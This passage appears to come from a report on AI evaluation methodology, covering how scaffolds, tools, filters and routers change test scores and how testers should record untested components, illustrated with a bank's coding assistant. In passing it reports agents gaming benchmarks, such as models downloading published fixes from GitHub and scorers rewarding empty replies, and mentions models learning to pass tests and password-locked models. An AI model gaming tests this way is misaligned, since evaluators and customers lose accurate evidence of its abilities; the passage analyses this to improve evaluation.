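The first criterion is easy to apply and matches what customers pay for. But it leaves out the database tool, which may be the riskiest part of the bank's system because the assistant could use it to expose customer records. The vendor's own combination is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several scaffolds on three benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of them but trailed the open-source OpenHands by 8 points on the third. OpenAI's Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra.

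A boundary at the interface suits outside testers, who can often only send requests and read the replies. But the vendor can change the system behind it without telling them. If the vendor launches the memory feature halfway through a test, the two halves cover different systems. Two interfaces to the same weights can also handle hidden reasoning differently, which contributed to the large gaps on ARC-AGI-3. Seeing the reasoning requires special access, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives to some outside evaluators.

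Material effect is the most appealing criterion in principle, but a tester has to measure the effect before drawing the boundary and decide how large an effect counts as "material". Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suggest rerunning the same configuration as a good baseline. They tested seven models with three scaffolds on coding tasks and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun. If removing a part changes no more outcomes than a rerun does, the tester has little evidence that the part matters for those tasks.

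The other difficulty is that material effect has no natural stopping point. The user's skill and the quality of the bank's old code also affect the result. A part can also matter for one result and not for another, and deciding which result we care about already means choosing a claim.

### Letting the claim decide

The following two claims about the bank's assistant need different test boundaries. "This model cannot break into a company network" is about what an attacker could do with the weights, so the test needs strong scaffolds and tools and no filters. "This assistant will not delete customer records" is about the bank's own setup, so the test needs the database tool, the filters and the access rights the bank has granted.

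In unclear cases, what the test must include also depends on the claim. The memory feature matters to a bank signing a two-year contract, but not to one that wants a repair finished this week. A claim about how many bugs the assistant repairs only requires the hidden reasoning to be running, while a claim that auditors can follow the assistant's decisions requires that they can read that reasoning.

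*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework from Salaudeen and colleagues. A reviewer starts with a property, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, and a claim about it. The reviewer then asks whether the test measures that property and covers all its relevant aspects.

Researchers often test one configuration and then make a much broader claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts in its collection of papers evaluating language models state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. It gives a hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small older model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical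 diagnosis". The paper argues that a capability claim is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the capability.

If the claim decides the boundary, whoever words the claim can choose a flattering one. A vendor could report that its model, without tools or internet access, completed none of 50 attack tasks. The claim would be true and the boundary would match it, but a customer whose product includes tools and internet access would learn almost nothing from it. Common Criteria has the same weakness when a vendor certifies only a small part of a product.

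*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. Where feasible, the parties set the standard of evidence before testing. An assessor then examines whether the evidence supports the way people will use the system. Claims conveyed by the product's interface count too, so a vendor that puts a "secure" badge on the assistant's screen can't rely on the narrow wording of its test report. The vendor supplies evidence about capabilities and limitations, while the bank has to justify using the assistant in its own setting.

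Agreeing on the claim in advance stops a vendor from moving the boundary after a bad result, but the vendor can still choose a narrow boundary at the start. The assessor therefore has to be able to reject the claim as irrelevant to the decision. An assessor whom the vendor selects and pays may be reluctant to reject it.

Even so, the claim is the best of the four criteria if it comes from the person who will rely on the result. Material effect then becomes a check on what the tester left out, and the tester should have to show that including those parts would not change the answer, as TPC and FDA already require in their fields.

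### "A passed, and B contains the same model"

People who rely on a partial test usually reason like this: configuration A passed, configuration B contains the same model, so B is acceptable. The conclusion doesn't follow without several further premises:

1. The test of A was large enough to support the pass.
2. B really does contain the same weights.
3. B's other parts do not make the result materially worse.
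4. The test tasks resemble what people will do with B.
5. A passed because it has the property in question, and not because it had learned to pass this test.
6. A result that was good enough for A is good enough for B.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three of these, on sample size, realistic tasks and learning to pass the test, as minimum requirements for inferring from a safety test how a system will behave in use.

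A sample can be too small even when the test finds no failures. If A gave no harmful answer to 300 randomly chosen requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/300. At that rate, a product that receives 100,000 such requests a day would give about 1,000 harmful answers a day.

Versions described as "the same model" may share only a name. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final version but available earlier, though it considers how to define "similar" an open scientific question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that results for one version do not transfer to later ones without configuration management, which means tracking exactly which version is which.

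The premise about B's other parts is the one people most often leave unstated, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three scaffold settings on AI research tasks, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

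Li and colleagues found much larger effects on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 63.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Claude leads GPT by only five tasks with OpenHands, which a rerun might erase, but GPT leads by nineteen with PI. If the pass mark were 50%, Claude would pass with OpenHands at 57% and fail with PI at 30%. Claude's weights were identical in both tests, but it would be wrong to infer from the pass with OpenHands that Claude would also pass with PI.

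The logs contain some possible reasons. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a model that starts a program that never ends may wait until the whole task times out. This happened in 34 PI runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT set its own time limits on most of its commands, so it had less need for the scaffold to set them. OpenHands had a different problem. It ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action, which stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, a third model, Kimi K3, kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

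These findings are compatible, because an average effect can be small even when individual effects are large. In Liu and Han's tests, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. Gringras's safety scores likewise moved in opposite directions for different models. Rankings also reverse easily when models have similar scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), six of nine comparisons between models reversed when the scaffold changed, but the models' scores with any one scaffold were within 5 points of each other. So the premise is reasonable to assume for an ordinary change of scaffold on an ordinary coding test. It isn't good enough when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, because the bank is using one particular combination of model and scaffold, which may behave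 differently from the average.

The remaining premises are about use. A vendor may have tested the assistant on public Python projects, while the bank's programs are forty-year-old COBOL. The system may also have learned to pass the test itself, as Volkswagen's cars were in effect built to do. A pass mark that allows one faulty repair in a hundred may be fine when a programmer checks every change, but not when the assistant works unattended overnight.

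The bank can repair much of the argument by running some of A's tasks on B, but it needs more than a handful. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a tester would detect a difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the tester would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

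If K(w, T) is the capability of weights w on tasks T, meaning the best score that any realistic configuration reaches, then for every realistic configuration c that contains those weights:

S(c, T) ≤ K(w, T)

Apart from sampling error, a score therefore sets only a lower bound on K. A score of 5% shows that K is at least 5%, but K could still be 90%. A success shows that at least one configuration has the capability, while a failure shows only that this configuration did not display it within this budget.

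*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded 5% of the time. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt, and 100% when it had several. Treating the first result as an upper limit would have underestimated the model by 95 percentage points.

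A model can fail a test for a trivial reason. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) begins with a model that seems unable to solve a task because a limit on output length cuts off its reply before the answer. Raising the limit might let the model succeed without changing its abilities.

Successes need checking too, because a high score proves a capability only if the system did the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents handle airline bookings. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and for these the scorer counted an empty reply as correct. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, slightly more than one based on GPT-4o. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from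 GitHub in 71% of their attempts, which proves that they can search the web but not that they can fix the software.

A real success may also be due mostly to the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the scaffold made the critical decisions, so seven models submitted identical output. The success still proves that the configuration can do the task, which may be all a customer wants to know, but it is little evidence of what any of the models would do in another scaffold.

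*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below. But that doesn't make a failure worthless as evidence. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a dangerous skill or lacks it, and that the test would reveal the skill in 80% of models that have it. If the test finds nothing, the probability that this model has the skill falls from 50% to:

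(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If a test would reveal the skill only 30% of the time when the model has it, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has the skill only to 41%. Experiments on password-locked models help estimate how often a test reveals a skill that is present.

Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar point about misuse. Testers only have to find what an attacker could get a model to do, so if testers who are better equipped than the attacker can't bring out a dangerous ability, that is useful evidence that the attacker couldn't either. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning can give testers this advantage, but testers lose most of it if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about a misaligned system acting by itself, because it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

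This asymmetry makes the argument from A to B particularly weak in tests for danger. In such tests, "A passed" usually means that nobody got A to do the harmful thing, and the argument infers from this that B would pass too, even though B may be more capable.

### When parts work together

A tester might hope to measure each part separately and add up the effects. Suppose a bare model solves 20% of a set of tasks. With a scaffold but no tools it solves 35%, with tools but only a minimal loop to run them it solves 30%, and with both it solves 70%. Adding the separate gains of 15 and 10 points predicts:

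20 + 15 + 10 = 45%

The measured result is 25 points higher. Statisticians call this difference an interaction:

interaction = S(both) − S(scaffold only) − S(tools only) + S(neither)

70 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 25

There is no unique way to divide the 25 points between the scaffold and the tools, because the tools add 10 points if they are added before the scaffold and 35 if they are added after it. This could happen if the tools produce useful information that the model loses unless a scaffold keeps it. A company that tested the parts separately and set its danger threshold at 50% would wrongly conclude that the full system was safe.

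The size of an interaction depends on how the tester combines the separate effects. Multiplying the shares of errors that remain predicts 43%, and multiplying the gains as ratios (1.75 for the scaffold and 1.5 for the tools) predicts 52.5%. Both predictions, like the one from adding points, are far below 70%, so the tester would have underestimated the result with any of the three methods.

Interactions can also be negative. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three tools on 400 mathematical statements that GPT-5.2 had to translate into Lean, the proof-checking language. One tool ran the Lean compiler and returned its error messages, another looked up definitions, and the third got a draft from a smaller specialised model. The table shows the share of faithful translations without the drafting tool.

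| Tools | Faithful translations | Gain over no tools in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | – |
| Looking up definitions | 33.00% | 13.25 |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | 41.50 |
| Both | 62.00% | 42.25 |

Adding the gains predicts 74.5%, which is 12.5 points more than the agent achieved. The two tools overlap because the compiler's error messages also reveal many wrong names and definitions. When the agent could look up definitions, it also ran the compiler about 30% less often, a benefit the score doesn't measure.

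Turning on every tool does not always give the best result. The drafting tool raised scores by about 4 points on average without compiler feedback and lowered them by about 2 with it. The agent with all three tools scored 60.5%, slightly below the agent with compiler feedback alone, though a gap that small could be chance.

### Why nobody can test everything

The only sure way to find every interaction is to test every combination. Suppose a vendor has 3 versions of the weights, 4 scaffolds, 4 sets of tools, 2 safeguard settings and 3 computing budgets:

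3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288 configurations

Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness on Terminal-Bench 4. At those prices, running all 288 configurations once on the 63 tasks would cost between about $85,000 and $360,000. Running each configuration three times to measure the noise would cost up to $1.1 million for this one benchmark. Each additional scaffold would add another 72 configurations.

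Researchers can test every combination in a smaller grid. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, or more than 19,000 combinations of model, scaffold and task. But the study's purpose was to compare scaffolds, and a vendor would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

### Choosing which configurations to run

Testers therefore have to choose, and each way of choosing misses something.

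| Strategy | Configurations out of 288 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typical configuration | 1 | Unusual customers and attackers |
| Strongest plausible configuration | A few, after a search | Untried combinations, and faults in ordinary use |
| One change at a time | 12 | Effects that need two or more changes |
| Sampling | 16 to 30, for example | Rare dangerous combinations |
| Safety margin | No extra runs | Any gap larger than the margin |

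The typical configuration suits a claim about what most customers get. It is also practical to test thoroughly, with many tasks and repeated runs. But the vendor needs usage records to know what is typical, and an average configuration can misrepresent customers who fall into two quite different groups. For example, half the customers might use the assistant without tools and the other half with a full set.

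For dangerous capabilities, the strongest plausible configuration is the better choice, and the EU's Code of Practice sets a similar standard. But nobody knows in advance which configuration is strongest. In the study by Li and colleagues, the best scaffold changed with the benchmark for four of the five models. The most expensive scaffold is not necessarily the best either. GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in PI but 52% in DeepSeek Harness, which cost more than four times as much. Testers should therefore try several strong scaffolds on the actual tasks. Even then, testing with an attacker's configuration can hide faults in the product.

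Changing one part at a time shows what each part does. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that comparing systems that differ in both model and scaffold cannot isolate the scaffold's effect. In the example with 288 configurations, changing one part at a time needs a baseline and 11 variations. However, this method can miss interactions between parts. In the invented example, a tester who starts from the bare model sees 20%, 35% and 30%, but never 70%.

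Starting from the full product is better, because the tester then measures the combination that customers use. Removing only the tools drops the score from 70% to 35%, and removing the scaffold alone drops it to 30%. The two losses add up to 75 points, more than the full product's score, a clear sign that the parts depend on each other.

Sampling covers a wider range of configurations. In pairwise testing, sixteen well-chosen configurations are enough to include every pair of choices at least once, such as each scaffold with each set of tools. This can expose a serious problem caused by two choices together, but it can miss one that requires three. Random sampling gives a fair picture of how much results vary, but it is poor at finding rare dangers. If 6 of the 288 configurations are dangerous, a random sample of 30 has about a 51% chance of missing all of them.

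Testers more often sample tasks than configurations. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on many benchmarks from its results on a few, and finds that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than the number. Predicting scores this way can save a lot of money, but adding tasks doesn't show how a model would do in a scaffold that nobody ran. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that even a benchmark with many observations may be uninformative for ranking models if tasks, scaffolds and their interactions cause most of the variation.

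Developers can use a safety margin to account for incomplete tests. If a capability becomes unacceptable at a test score of 50%, a developer might act at 35%. The European Commission's chapter requires the margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. It also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is the most useful guide to the size of the margin. If better scaffolds later raised the scores of a developer's last five models by 10 to 25 points, a 15-point margin is too small.

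A margin can cover errors of a familiar size, but it can't replace the search for a stronger configuration. No sensible margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%, because a margin of 66 points would rule out almost any model.

A bank choosing a coding assistant should probably test its own full configuration and then change one part at a time. A developer looking for dangerous capabilities should put most of its effort into testing several strong configurations and add a margin based on its past errors. Sampling configurations suits researchers who want to generalize about models or scaffolds.

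### When to test again

Even a good choice of configurations goes out of date. UK AISI suggests testing at points where risk may have risen meaningfully, and it gives three kinds of event:

- A model exceeds the previous state of the art, during training or after release.
- The system changes significantly after release, for example through new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, a longer context window or a new fine-tuning service.
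- Something changes outside the company, such as the release of a new agent framework or the discovery of a new way to get around safeguards.

The last of these is easy to overlook because the vendor has done nothing and the version number stays the same. For example, when the Naptime scaffold appeared, GPT-4 Turbo's earlier 5% score became a bad guide to what the model could do.

The European Commission's chapter adds further triggers, including a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Developers must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, and update their report if one occurs. This is a good rule, because a developer who has written down "no access to live networks" can't easily argue later that such access makes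 no difference. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which covers groups of AI agents that share resources, goes further and calls for new certification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rules. It also argues that the test procedure, not the numbers, carries over to a new deployment. Recertifying after every change is sound advice for a system that rarely changes, but it would be hard to do for a coding assistant. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day. They also cite a finding that 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain in score but nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed.

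A full test after every release would therefore mostly measure noise. It is more practical to run a small automated test after each release, and a full one when the result changes by more than it would between reruns of the same version. UK AISI already uses similar tiers. It starts with light, automated tests that take a few days. If they show something worrying or surprising, it spends one or two weeks on more careful work and then, if necessary, several weeks on tests with outside experts. It says it doesn't yet know how often the light tests miss something that the heavier ones would find.

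The small test should compare each release with the last version that had a full test, not with the release before it. Otherwise, a safety score could fall 15 points over thirty releases, half a point at a time, without any comparison showing a drop large enough to flag.

Customers have to watch for some triggers themselves. The vendor won't know that the bank has given its database tool permission to change records as well as read them, or that programmers have stopped checking the assistant's repairs. These changes leave the vendor's product as it was, but either could make the old result irrelevant to the bank.

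## How to record what was tested and what was left out

The bank can compare its setup with the tested one only if the testers recorded what they ran, and often they don't. Only 5.6% of published papers on models that can use tools disclose whether the model used any. Official guidance increasingly calls for such details, though it covers the parts testers used more fully than the parts they left out.

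### What current guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March, but NIST appears not to have published a final version yet.

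Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that, under the NIST draft, evaluators should document their test settings, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft also describes publishing transcripts (step-by-step logs of what a model did) as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers think the draft concentrates too much on capability and too little on reliability. An agent that solves 70% of tasks might fail the same 30% every time, or a different 30% on each run. The bank could keep the agent away from the tasks it fails only if they were the same each time. The researchers therefore want evaluators to run every task several times and report how much the outcomes vary. The draft also covers only automated benchmarks, so it doesn't explain how to record an attempt by human experts to get past a filter.

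In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to record the model version, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The guide also advises them to name the company that runs the model, because companies can run the same weights with different limits on text length or different degrees of compression. Evaluators should document whether safeguards were on or off, justify that choice, and describe any jailbreaks they tried. The network also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded, so that readers can judge whether the final setup was a fair test.

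The network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents, including the *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's protocol is an example to adapt rather than a standard, and it dates from 2024, before today's coding assistants. An evaluator of such an assistant therefore has to combine several documents. This gap is a problem because the setup matters most for agents. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

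Measure 10.1 in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to document how their models are integrated into AI systems and to keep the records. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that this measure covers documentation only for models with systemic risk. A start-up that builds a scaffold or a bank that adds a database tool has no duties under the measure.

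Customers may also see little of this documentation. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, a developer doesn't have to publish even a summary of its risk report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The chapter stops short of requiring a list of omissions. According to its glossary, a developer can support the claim that a result holds outside the test by documenting how the test environment differs from real use, but may use other methods instead.

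### How much evaluators report

Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract test settings from the full text of almost 4,800 academic papers published between 2022 and early 2026. The table gives the share of papers that disclosed each detail, counting only papers to which the detail applied.

| Detail | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
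| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

The share of papers disclosing every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. Coding papers were especially unlikely to give dates; 5% did, compared with 28% of medical papers.

Researchers report which model they tested much more often than which tools it had. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model's version but only 6.3% reported whether it had web access. Many authors who don't mention tools probably didn't use any, but a reader can't tell their papers from those whose authors used tools and forgot to say so.

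Results outside academic papers have similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results from leaderboards, developers and outside evaluators. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Every agent benchmark result lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.

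They also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have published the details in places the researchers' software didn't read, but a customer comparing scores might not find them there either.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe finding two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two reports used different scaffolds, and the developers of the official scaffold had since changed its version label, so it was hard to tell even which official version the first report had used.

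They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed their methods. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or identified the exact test environment. One person did all the scoring, so the averages are rough, but a few scoring errors would not change the conclusion that the agent papers reported these two details poorly.

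### What the record should identify

A record should begin by stating the claim the test is meant to support and any relationship between the evaluator and the vendor. The AAIMES Network post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the network's Canadian member, recommends including both. The record should then identify the weights, the scaffold, the tools and their permissions, the safeguards, the computing budget, the interface and the date.

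A name is often not enough to identify these things. A vendor can put new weights behind an old API name without telling anyone, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi want the date of every run recorded. They also distinguish labels from fingerprints. A label such as "latest" can refer to different files on different days, whereas a fingerprint is a string of characters calculated from the files, so it changes whenever they do.

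For the scaffold, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends recording when the agent stops, when it retries, and what happens to old messages as the context window fills. For tools, its list includes network access, the format of errors returned to the model, and which actions the agent is permitted to take. A template suggested in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also has entries for the agent's memory and level of autonomy.

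These sources explain how to describe what the testers ran. To show what the testers left out, the record also needs a status for every component of the product. The five statuses below are a new proposal and do not come from any of the guidance.

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Tested | The component was running and the tasks made use of it |
| Present but not tested | The product has the component, but it was missing from the test or no task made use of it |
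| Deliberately disabled | The testers switched it off for a reason they give |
| Replaced by a substitute | Something else did its job during the test |
| Unknown | The testers could not find out whether it was running |

"Present but not tested" includes components that the tasks never triggered, such as Volkswagen's road mode during laboratory tests. If parts of a component have different statuses, the testers should give each part its own row.

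It is acceptable to record a version as unknown. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) includes a table of the AI tools that helped with the research. The table gives a version for most of them, but the entry for ChatGPT is "Model/version not retained in the research record". For one use of Claude Code, it lists the model that the researchers "requested", which is a careful choice of word because users know which model they asked for but can't always confirm which one they got.

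The proposal also includes three more entries for each part that wasn't tested as the customer will use it. The first is the source of any knowledge about the part: a measurement made elsewhere, the vendor's description, the testers' inference from similar products, or "unknown". A measurement is usually the best source if the record names the configuration it came from. The second entry is the likely effect on the result, and the third is the change that would require a new test.

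### The coding assistant's record

Suppose an independent laboratory tests a coding assistant for a bank and finds that it repairs 124 of 200 faulty programs (62%). The bank wants to know how many repairs its programmers can expect, so the record describes the assistant as the bank plans to use it.

| Component | As the bank plans to use it | Status in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Bank's fine-tuned version 2 | Replaced by a substitute: the vendor's standard weights of 3 September |
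| Scaffold | Release 4.2.1, with its fingerprint | Tested |
| File reader and editor | Can change files in the project folder | Tested |
| Terminal | Can reach the internet | Replaced by a substitute: an isolated terminal |
| Web search | Available for every task | Present but not tested: the logs show no searches |
| Database tool | Can read and change customer records | Present but not tested |
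| Request filter | Release 7 | Deliberately disabled, so that it could not block repairs |
| Router | Runs on the vendor's server, if there is one | Unknown |
| Usual budget | Medium reasoning effort, one attempt, 30 minutes | Tested |
| Larger budget | High reasoning effort, which programmers can select | Present but not tested |
| Interface | Vendor's API | Tested |

The test ran from 12 to 14 October 2026. The unknown router also casts some doubt on the first row. If the vendor's server sent difficult requests to another model, some of the 124 repairs came from weights the laboratory did not request.

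The second table covers the parts that the laboratory left out, replaced or could not identify.

| Part | Source of knowledge | Likely effect on the 62% | Test again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's fine-tuned weights | Inferred from other fine-tuned models | Could go either way; refusals may also be weaker | Before the bank relies on the result, and after any further training |
| Terminal with internet access | Stated by the vendor | Probably a small rise, because the assistant can download missing software | The bank opens the connection |
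| Web search | Measured elsewhere, with an older scaffold | A rise of up to 3 points | Programmers start giving it tasks that need searches |
| Database tool | Unknown | Probably none on repairs; the risk to customer records is unknown | Before the tool can change real records |
| Request filter | Measured elsewhere: it wrongly blocked 2% of repair requests | A fall of about 1 point | The vendor releases a new filter |
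| Router | Unknown | Could go either way | The vendor explains or changes its routing |
| High reasoning effort | Stated by the vendor | Probably a rise | The bank makes it the default |

Assuming that a blocked request counts as a failure and that the filter blocks easy and hard repairs equally often, the expected score with the filter is 62% × 0.98, or about 61%. If the filter mostly blocks repairs to login pages and other security code, the average would still fall by a point or two, but programmers who maintain that code could see a much larger drop.

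The bank can use the last column to plan its own tests. It should run the repair tasks on its fine-tuned weights before it relies on the 62%. It should also test the database tool on a copy of the customer records, with tasks that could lead the assistant to change something it shouldn't. Testing the filter can probably wait, because somebody has already measured it and the expected effect is small.

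The vendor's planned memory feature is not in either table because it isn't part of the product yet. It needs a row as soon as the vendor switches it on.

### Why "not tested" is not a zero

Suppose the laboratory also measures how well the assistant writes automated tests (70%) and explains code (84%). With the 62% for repairs, the average is:

(62 + 70 + 84) / 3 = 72%

A fourth category, database work, was not tested. If someone enters it as zero, the average falls to:

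(62 + 70 + 84 + 0) / 4 = 54%

The assistant now looks 18 points worse because of tasks it was never given. Its average over all four categories could be anywhere from 54% to 79%, depending on how it would score in the untested category.

That mistake is unfair to the vendor, but in a test for danger it makes the product look safer. If a model completes 20% of a set of attack tasks without network tools and nobody has tested it with them, recording the untested condition as zero gives an average of 10%. A reader might conclude that the risk is half what the only measurement suggests, although network tools would probably make the model more dangerous.

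Leaving the category out of the average avoids the false zero but rewards vendors for skipping their weakest areas. If the assistant would have scored 30% on database work, its average over all four categories would be 61.5%, so the vendor gains more than 10 points by not running that test. An average should therefore always appear with a list of the categories it leaves out.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave an entry out of their scores only when a question doesn't apply to a paper. If a paper should have disclosed something and didn't, they score that entry zero. This is correct because they are measuring disclosure. It would be wrong to score a missing capability test as zero, because the lack of a test is not a failure by the model.

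"Not capable" is a much stronger claim than "not tested". Even a score of zero may not support it, because a model can score zero by refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did with the biology questions. Before writing "not capable", a tester needs a result from a configuration that could have revealed the ability.

A blank cell is risky too, because some software treats blanks as zeros. It is safer to write "not tested" in full.

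### Rewriting a summary

Most people will read one sentence about the test and never open the tables. A careless summary of the laboratory's work might be:

> The bank's coding assistant fixes 62% of bugs and cannot change customer records.

The first half gives the bank's version a score that belongs to the vendor's standard weights. The second half turns an untested tool into a safety finding, even though the bank has given that tool permission to change records. An accurate version is longer:

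> In October 2026, the vendor's standard assistant repaired 62% of 200 faulty programs (95% confidence interval: 55% to 69%). It used an isolated terminal and ran at medium reasoning effort with its request filter off. The laboratory did not test the bank's fine-tuned version or the tool that gives the assistant access to customer records.

If there is room for only one short sentence, the omissions should have priority over the settings:

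> The standard assistant repaired 62% of test bugs, but nobody has tested the bank's own version or its access to customer records.

Software can also produce summaries in plain wording like this. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy specialists, who had little time for technical detail and wanted clear conclusions, so the researchers' website has a summary view for such readers. This view displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" instead of the list of missing settings that a technical user would see.

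### Trade secrets and information for attackers

A record can identify a component without revealing it. Vendors may otherwise object that a detailed record would let competitors copy a scaffold or system prompt that may have taken months to develop. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a fingerprint of the system prompt instead of the full text. The bank can then see that the vendor changed the prompt between October and December, but not what changed or whether the change matters.

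A confidential annex can hold the details that a fingerprint hides. The EU's Code already works partly this way, since developers send their safety documents to the AI Office, which the AI Act requires to keep them confidential. An annex is valuable only if somebody independent of the vendor reads it and can contradict the public version. If only the vendor and an auditor it pays have access, the bank still has to trust the vendor's description.

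The statuses themselves should stay public. A vendor gives away very little by disclosing that a filter was off during a test, and customers can badly misread the score if they don't know this.

Information that helps attackers is a better reason for secrecy. The AAIMES Network recommends withholding dangerous test questions and the techniques that got past a safeguard, and it distinguishes three audiences. If the laboratory had tested the request filter against jailbreaks, it could divide its findings like this:

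| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Public | The filter's version, the date, and the fact that some attempts succeeded |
| Trusted bodies, such as government AI institutes | The success rate for each kind of technique |
| The vendor | The exact prompts, so that it can fix the filter |

The network also advises evaluators to keep a large share of their test questions private, because developers might otherwise train new models on them. Keeping questions private makes a test harder to repeat, so evaluators should at least describe how they created and checked the questions.

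A list of untested parts is usually worth publishing, even though it could help an attacker by suggesting where to look for weaknesses. An attacker can try the product anyway, while a customer may not know that a part is untested. An exception is a specific flaw, which belongs in the restricted versions until the vendor fixes it.

Tiered disclosure can also become an excuse for publishing almost nothing. The AAIMES Network wants transparency to be the default. To make abuse harder, the public version should also name each category of withheld information and the reason for withholding it, though the network's post does not include this rule. Readers could then tell whether the testers found nothing or withheld what they found.

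### The cost of keeping records

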